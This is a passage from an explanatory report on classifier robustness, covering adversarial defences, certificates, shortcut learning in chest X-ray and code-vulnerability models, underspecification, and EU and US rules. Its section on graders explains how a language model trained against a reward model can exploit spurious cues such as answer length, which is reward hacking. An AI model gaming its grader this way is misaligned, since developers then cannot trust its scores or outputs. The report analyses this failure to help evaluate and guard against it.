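Rules alone made the network slightly less robust to PGD attacks. Sarvestani and colleagues conclude that symbolic logic is not enough by itself but improves adversarial training, reporting a gain of 17 points over training with PGD alone. That comparison is unreliable because the network trained with PGD alone had an accuracy of 4.5% on unaltered pictures and did far better under attack. This should be impossible with a strong attack, since an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so something probably went wrong in training or testing. The comparison with FGSM training is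 more credible and suggests a gain of about 8 points under PGD attacks.

Even there, the extra attribute labels may have helped as much as the rules did. Testing a network trained to predict shapes and colours, but not penalised for breaking the rules, would separate the two effects.

Other systems still use the knowledge when they classify. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues give the example of an altered stop sign that a network reads as "speed limit 45" while people still see a stop sign. Knowledge about how the two signs differ, such as in shape, could expose the mistake. They wanted a defence against many kinds of attack because new attacks keep defeating existing defences and certificates cover only small changes. But if a system checks shape with another neural network, an attacker may be able to fool both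 networks at once.

### Proving that an answer will not change

Robustness certificates can cover rules as well as networks. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) rewrite the rules as additions, subtractions and multiplications applied to the network's outputs. They start with the range of values each pixel could take within the budget and calculate a range for every later number, including the probability of the final answer.

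One of their examples is a car with two networks. The first detects red lights and cars in front, and the second decides whether to brake or accelerate. The rules are that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and that it must do exactly one of the two actions. The probability that the networks' outputs satisfy these rules is

(1 − car in front) × (1 − red light) × accelerate + brake

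where each name stands for a probability. Suppose that, whatever the attacker does within the budget, the probabilities of a red light, a car in front and braking each stay between 0.1 and 0.2, and that of accelerating stays between 0.8 and 0.9. The lowest possible result is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.612. This is above 0.5, so the method certifies the picture.

The true minimum is higher. The probabilities of braking and accelerating must add up to 1, so they cannot both be at their lowest, and the result cannot fall below 0.676. Ignoring such connections makes the calculation fast, but the method then sometimes fails to certify a safe picture. An exact calculation may have to check all 2ⁿ combinations of highest and lowest values for n network outputs.

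Manginas and colleagues tested the method on sums of handwritten digits, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.001. The share of examples they could certify fell from 90.6% for two digits to 76.7% for five. This roughly matches what would happen if each digit had a 95% chance of passing, since 0.95² is 0.90 and 0.95⁵ is 0.77. The addition rule cannot make up for a digit that fails. A more exact but much slower method certified 78.3% of the five-digit sums, so the approximation lost only 1.6 percentage points.

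On dashcam pictures, the certified share fell from 96.8% at a budget of 0.00001 to 82.6% at 0.0001 and 0% at 0.001. Even the largest budget allows each colour value to change by only a quarter of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, and Richards and colleagues used one 30 times as large in most of their image attacks. The 0% result means that the method could not certify any picture, though attacks might still fail on some of them. Training the networks to be easier to verify might allow larger budgets.

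Even a successful proof covers only the stated property. In the driving example, a certificate guarantees that the two networks continue to agree, but not that either is correct. If an attack makes the first network miss a red light and the second one accelerate, their outputs still satisfy the rules.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) addresses the related problem that many properties people care about are hard to express as limits on pixel changes. It introduces a language in which a property can refer to the output of another neural network, such as one that recognises stop signs. A prototype checked such properties for networks trained on traffic signs and handwritten digits, and produced counterexamples when a proof failed. The guarantee depends on how accurately the other network captures the intended property.

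### Unfamiliar data

The benefit of rules again depends on the task under natural changes such as noise, blur and fog. Richards and colleagues measured what share of their accuracy classifiers lost to these and similar corruptions. On three-digit sums, classifiers with rules lost 35% and those without lost 48%. On CIFAR-10 and the leaves, both kinds lost about the same share.

Cunnington and colleagues tested FFNSL, their rule-learning program, on unfamiliar pictures. In one task, a trained network recognised playing cards, and the program had to learn which of four players had won. The researchers replaced some cards with ones from differently designed decks, which the network often misread. In another task, they rotated handwritten digits by 90 degrees. The learned rules were more accurate than random forests and neural networks that used the same card or digit recogniser and the same amount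 of data, until about 80% of the test data had been changed. The program gave less weight to examples where the recogniser's confidence was low, which helped it learn the right rule from partly wrong data, but the recogniser still misread the unfamiliar cards.

Tests on written logic problems provide similar evidence. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) tested LINC, a system in which a language model translates a problem into formal logic and a theorem prover works out the answer. When the researchers altered the problems to contradict ordinary facts, LINC lost less than 5 points of accuracy, while most purely neural methods lost more than 10. But the neural methods were generally more accurate on both the original and the altered problems, so a small drop in accuracy is not enough reason to prefer a system.

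Rules are most useful when a wrong answer would conflict with something the attacker cannot change, such as a known number, or with several concepts that are hard to manipulate at the same time. The rules can then block or correct the answer. They do not protect against an attack that makes a network detect all the features of a speed-limit sign, including the right shape, colour and number, because that answer breaks no rule.

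## What do test results tell you about a deployed classifier?

A high average can hide a group of cases on which a classifier usually fails. Suppose that in 95% of test cases a spurious feature points to the correct label, and that a classifier gets 98% of those cases right but only 40% of the others. Its average accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%

If the two groups become equally common after deployment, accuracy falls to 69%, even though the classifier is no worse on either group.

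The average does set some limits. With an error rate of 4.9%, a group that makes up a share p of the test cases must have an accuracy of at least

1 − 0.049/p

A classifier with 95.1% overall accuracy on a test set could be as low as 75.5% accurate on a group that makes up a fifth of the cases, and as low as 2% on a group that makes up 5%. It could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 4.9%.

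Measuring the small group's accuracy takes more data than measuring the average. A test set of 1,000 cases gives the average accuracy to within about 1.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Only 50 of those cases belong to the small group, so if its measured accuracy is 40%, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%.

### Documented cases

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 34.2% showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen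 one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower when the two sources were tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

The combined score is higher because knowing the hospital is enough to rank most pairs of X-rays correctly. If you pair each X-ray that shows pneumonia with each one that doesn't, then in about 73% of pairs the one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. In another 25%, both come from the same source, so ranking by hospital gives a tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that ranks by hospital and ignores the X-ray itself.

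A separate network identified the source of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays more than 99.9% of the time, but this doesn't show that the pneumonia detector used that information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each source and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. When both sources had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well on Indiana X-rays as on new X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. When one source had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score on those two sources rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the Indiana score of 0.815 is 0.745 to 0.885.

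This problem was more extreme in early datasets for detecting COVID-19, because all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset by combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letters marking the patient's left or right side, predicted the label perfectly.

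A network trained on this dataset lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks did no better. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first dataset, although their positive and negative examples came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues confirmed some of the shortcuts by editing X-rays. Swapping the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image changed the network's predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, as if the patient had been positioned differently, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

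Some shortcuts also worked at the new hospitals. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex in both. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network can use sex as a shortcut and still do well at the new ones. So the half of the performance that remained in the external test was not all due to signs of disease.

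Imaging Technology News reported evidence that multiple hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that such models were rarely or never used clinically. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* reports that a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues found models for detecting COVID-19 from X-rays and CT scans unfit for clinical use because of flaws and biases. Newer methods try to prevent shortcuts during training. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes one that also gives the network a record of where radiologists looked.

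Shortcuts can affect a whole field's benchmarks. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, reviewed 81 papers on using machine learning to find security flaws in software. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function, a small unit of a program, was vulnerable. They trained a simple classifier using only how often each word appeared in the function, with no information about the code's structure. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

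| Dataset | Leading method | Word counts only |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

They also examined samples of the functions by hand and confirmed 151 as vulnerable. In every case, it was impossible to tell that the function was vulnerable without seeing other parts of the program. One function, for example, crashes if another part of the program makes it divide by zero. For 82 of 90 supposedly secure functions, they could also invent a setting in which the function would be vulnerable.

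Risse and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the high scores. That may be too strong, since a function that divides without checking for zero is presumably riskier than one that checks, even if nobody can be certain without more context. They acknowledge that they did not prove the leading methods use spurious features. The DiverseVul result also suggests that word counts are less useful in some datasets.

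However, earlier work by Risse and Böhme supports their suspicion. They found that leading detectors were barely better than chance at telling a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Training the detectors on code rewritten without changing its behavior made them fit those particular rewrites, much as adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

### Graders and reward models

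In these cases, nobody was trying to exploit the classifier. A learned grader's errors are more likely to be exploited, because the system it grades changes in response to its scores. Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Suppose that in the reward model's training data, people usually preferred the longer of two answers because it happened to be more thorough. Length is then a spurious feature, and training will reward the language model for padding its answers.

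Even without further training, choosing answers by their scores can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a reward model judges 99% of answers correctly, but the other 1% are bad answers with a misleading cue that earns them the highest possible score. If a system generates 100 independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one has the cue is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

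The system will therefore choose a bad answer about 63% of the time. With 500 answers, it will do so more than 99% of the time. Testing the reward model on randomly chosen answers would still show 99% accuracy. Training on the scores can worsen the problem by making answers with the cue more common.

The effect resembles an adversarial attack, although no one intends it. Reward training changes the language model in whatever direction raises the score, much as PGD changes an image in whatever direction raises a classifier's loss. PGD can make only small changes to the image, but a language model can write an entirely different answer, so it can exploit large spurious features as well as fragile ones. Developers often penalize the model for moving too far from the original model, which works like a loose limit on perturbation size.

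A grader's accuracy on answers from before the training is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be afterwards. A better test would be to compare the grader's scores with new human judgments of the trained system's answers, and to repeat the comparison as training continues.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes a slower feedback loop, in which a film recommendation system changes what viewers like and therefore the data it later receives. In both cases, using the system causes the distribution shift.

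### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two classifiers with the same test score may behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Such a procedure provides no way to choose the one that will also work on data from other distributions.

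They distinguish this from cases in which a spurious feature improves the test score. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. The marks may reflect information missing from the photograph, so the classifier with the best test score has to use them. With underspecification, by contrast, a classifier that uses only core features could score just as well. Shah and colleagues' data, in which a simple feature and a complex one both predicted the label perfectly, is an extreme example.

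To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images, varying only the random elements of the last stage of training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

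| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, a ResNet-50 one standard deviation above the average scores 22.1%, and one the same distance below scores 17.3%. You could predict little of this difference from their ImageNet accuracy, which was only weakly related to accuracy on the corrupted images, partly because it hardly varied between models. Miller and colleagues found straight-line relationships across models with a much wider range of accuracy, so the two findings are compatible.

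Networks with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. On average, two of the ResNet-50s gave different answers on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%, so more training data reduced the disagreement without removing it.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical networks. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values of the last stage. The copies' scores varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on ordinary test images. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but one copy's were clearly less reliable than the other's for the unfamiliar type.

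A test result applies only to the network tested. A network retrained on the same data may have the same accuracy but fail on different inputs.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests that underspecification could unify shortcut learning, distribution shift and adversarial robustness. All three do involve underspecification, in that ordinary test data do not determine how a classifier behaves on other inputs. But underspecification can't be the whole explanation, because using the ink marks, or the hospital in Zech and colleagues' data, improved the test score. Removing that kind of shortcut can lower accuracy on the original distribution, whereas choosing a better classifier from several with equal scores need not. *Predicting is not Understanding* also warns that a good score on shifted data does not guarantee reliability, since an underspecified classifier may do well on one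 shift by accident.

### What each kind of evidence guarantees

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Average performance on new cases from the same source | Small groups, new settings and attacks |
| Worst-group accuracy | A minimum for any mix of the listed groups | Unlisted groups and changes within a group |
| Robust accuracy | Performance against the attacks tried, within a stated budget | Stronger attacks, larger changes and new settings |
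| Certificate | No change within the budget will alter the answer on a given input | Whether the answer is right, and the effect of larger changes |
| Confidence score | If calibrated, how often answers with that score are right | Groups and settings where this relationship differs |
| Saliency map | An estimate of which parts of the input affected the answer | What the network detected there |
| Concept inspection | Which concepts the classifier reported | Whether they mean what their names suggest |

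Worst-group accuracy gives a firmer guarantee than average accuracy. In the example with accuracies of 98% and 40%, no mix of the two groups can bring the average below 40%, apart from sampling error. But this holds only if the cases within each group stay the same. A new scanner, for example, could reduce accuracy in both groups.

If a classifier labels a landbird as a waterbird because of the lake behind it, a robustness certificate proves only that small changes to the image won't affect the wrong label. The certificate may even cover changes that should alter the label, as it did for the digits in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments.

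Confidence scores have the same problem as averages. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on, say, 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence. If the classifier in the opening example reported 95.1% confidence on every case, it would be perfectly calibrated overall but wrong on most cases in the smaller group.

Calibration can also fail when a disease becomes more or less common, even if the classifier uses only core features. Suppose a network is calibrated at Mount Sinai, where the odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658, or about 0.52. At NIH, the odds are about 0.012. If the disease looks the same in both places, the odds for each X-ray at NIH are the network's odds multiplied by

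0.012 / 0.52 ≈ 0.023

A reported probability of 50% (odds of 1) should then be only about 2.3%. Zech and colleagues plotted predictions against actual rates of pneumonia, where accurate probabilities give a line with a slope of 1. The slopes ranged from 0.047, for a network trained at Mount Sinai and used at NIH, to 10.4, for one trained at NIH and used at Mount Sinai. Much of this variation could be due to the hospitals' different pneumonia rates. People can correct the probabilities for a known rate, but the correction does not stop a network from relying on a shortcut.

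Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, the maps highlighted side markers and image edges, which the researchers could then edit. A map that highlights the lungs is less informative, because the network may be responding to that area's brightness or compression rather than to disease. A neuro-symbolic classifier's concepts are easier to read than a map, but the classifier can output "red light" when it has detected a pedestrian.

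### A sequence of checks

No single test covers both weaknesses, but cheap checks can identify cues for more expensive ones to investigate. A reasonable order is:

1. Write down what should determine the label, and check that the input contains it. Then train a simple classifier on information that should not matter, such as the hospital or word counts. This takes some expert time and often very little computing. A high score is a warning, but a low one does not rule out a subtler shortcut.
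2. Break down the results by site, equipment, population and any cue that the first check identified. This requires group labels and enough cases in each group. It misses groups that nobody thought to list.
3. Test the classifier on recent data from the place where people will use it. This may require permission, data collection and new labels. A shortcut that works in both places will go unnoticed.
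4. Change one suspected cue at a time and see whether the answer changes, using random edits of the same size for comparison. This can show that a cue affects the answer, but each cue needs its own test, and a clumsy edit may cause errors by itself.
5. Train several copies with different random seeds and compare them on the earlier tests. Ten copies cost about ten times as much to train, and usually only the developer can do it. If all the copies agree, they may have learned the same shortcut.
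6. If anyone could gain from fooling the classifier, attack it with small perturbations and with the cues found so far, separately and together. This requires expertise and, for the strongest attacks, access to the network. A failed attack does not prove that a better one would fail.
7. After deployment, compare a sample of answers with the truth. This costs labels for as long as the classifier is in use, and problems may cause harm before the sample reveals them.

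The second, third and fourth checks correspond to the three kinds of stress test that D'Amour and colleagues describe: stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations.

For the last check, a rule of thumb is that if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A sample of 300 without an error therefore suggests a rate below 1%. But if a group makes up 5% of cases, only about 15 of the 300 will come from it, and the same rule gives a limit of 20% for that group. Sampling more heavily from suspected groups gives better information from the same number of cases.

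A hospital that buys a finished product can do the second, third and last checks itself, but will usually depend on the developer for the fifth. The third check is probably the most useful before a purchase, because it measures performance where the hospital needs it. A shortcut that still works there does no immediate harm, but it may fail when the scanner, patients or procedures change, so the check is worth repeating after any such change.

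### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act deals with both weaknesses in one article, *Article 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*. The article applies to high-risk systems, which include some used in education, employment, law enforcement and medical devices. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of all three properties and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

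The article then separates failures by their cause. Its fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and its fifth covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data. Nolte and colleagues interpret the first group as robustness problems and the second as cybersecurity problems.

A spurious feature can fall into either group. Suppose a sticker makes a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The error concerns robustness if someone put the sticker there as decoration, and cybersecurity if they wanted to cause a crash. The classifier has the same weakness in both cases, so a company that gives the two requirements to separate teams could test for it twice or not at all.

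Nolte and colleagues point out that the requirements also differ in strength. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental failures but only "resilient" to attacks, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers. The Act does not define robustness or specify how to measure consistent performance. A classifier may also look more robust under one accuracy measure than under another. An annex to the Act requires accuracy for the specific groups of people the system is intended for, as well as overall accuracy. This is similar to worst-group accuracy, but it does not obviously cover groups defined by a background or a scanner.

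None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for checking compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
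| Listed uses, such as education, employment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks, including adversarial examples and backdoors, by the type of system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also describes defences and their limits. The guidance is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws can also cause failures when nobody is attacking, but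 place those outside the report's scope, so an organisation that uses it still needs another way to look for accidental failures due to spurious correlations.

American guidance on medical devices is more relevant to the problem that Zech and colleagues found. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft with non-binding recommendations. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft encourages developers to test performance across representative populations, address bias early and watch for changes in performance after a device goes on sale. These measures could reveal a spurious correlation, but they don't test a device against an attacker. In an agenda, the FDA puts the final version on its B-list of lower-priority documents.

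The FDA has finalized related guidance on planned changes to such devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Such a plan describes in advance how a manufacturer will update a device and check the result. D'Amour and colleagues' findings suggest that these checks should include tests on unfamiliar cameras and separate groups of patients after every retraining, even if average accuracy has not changed.
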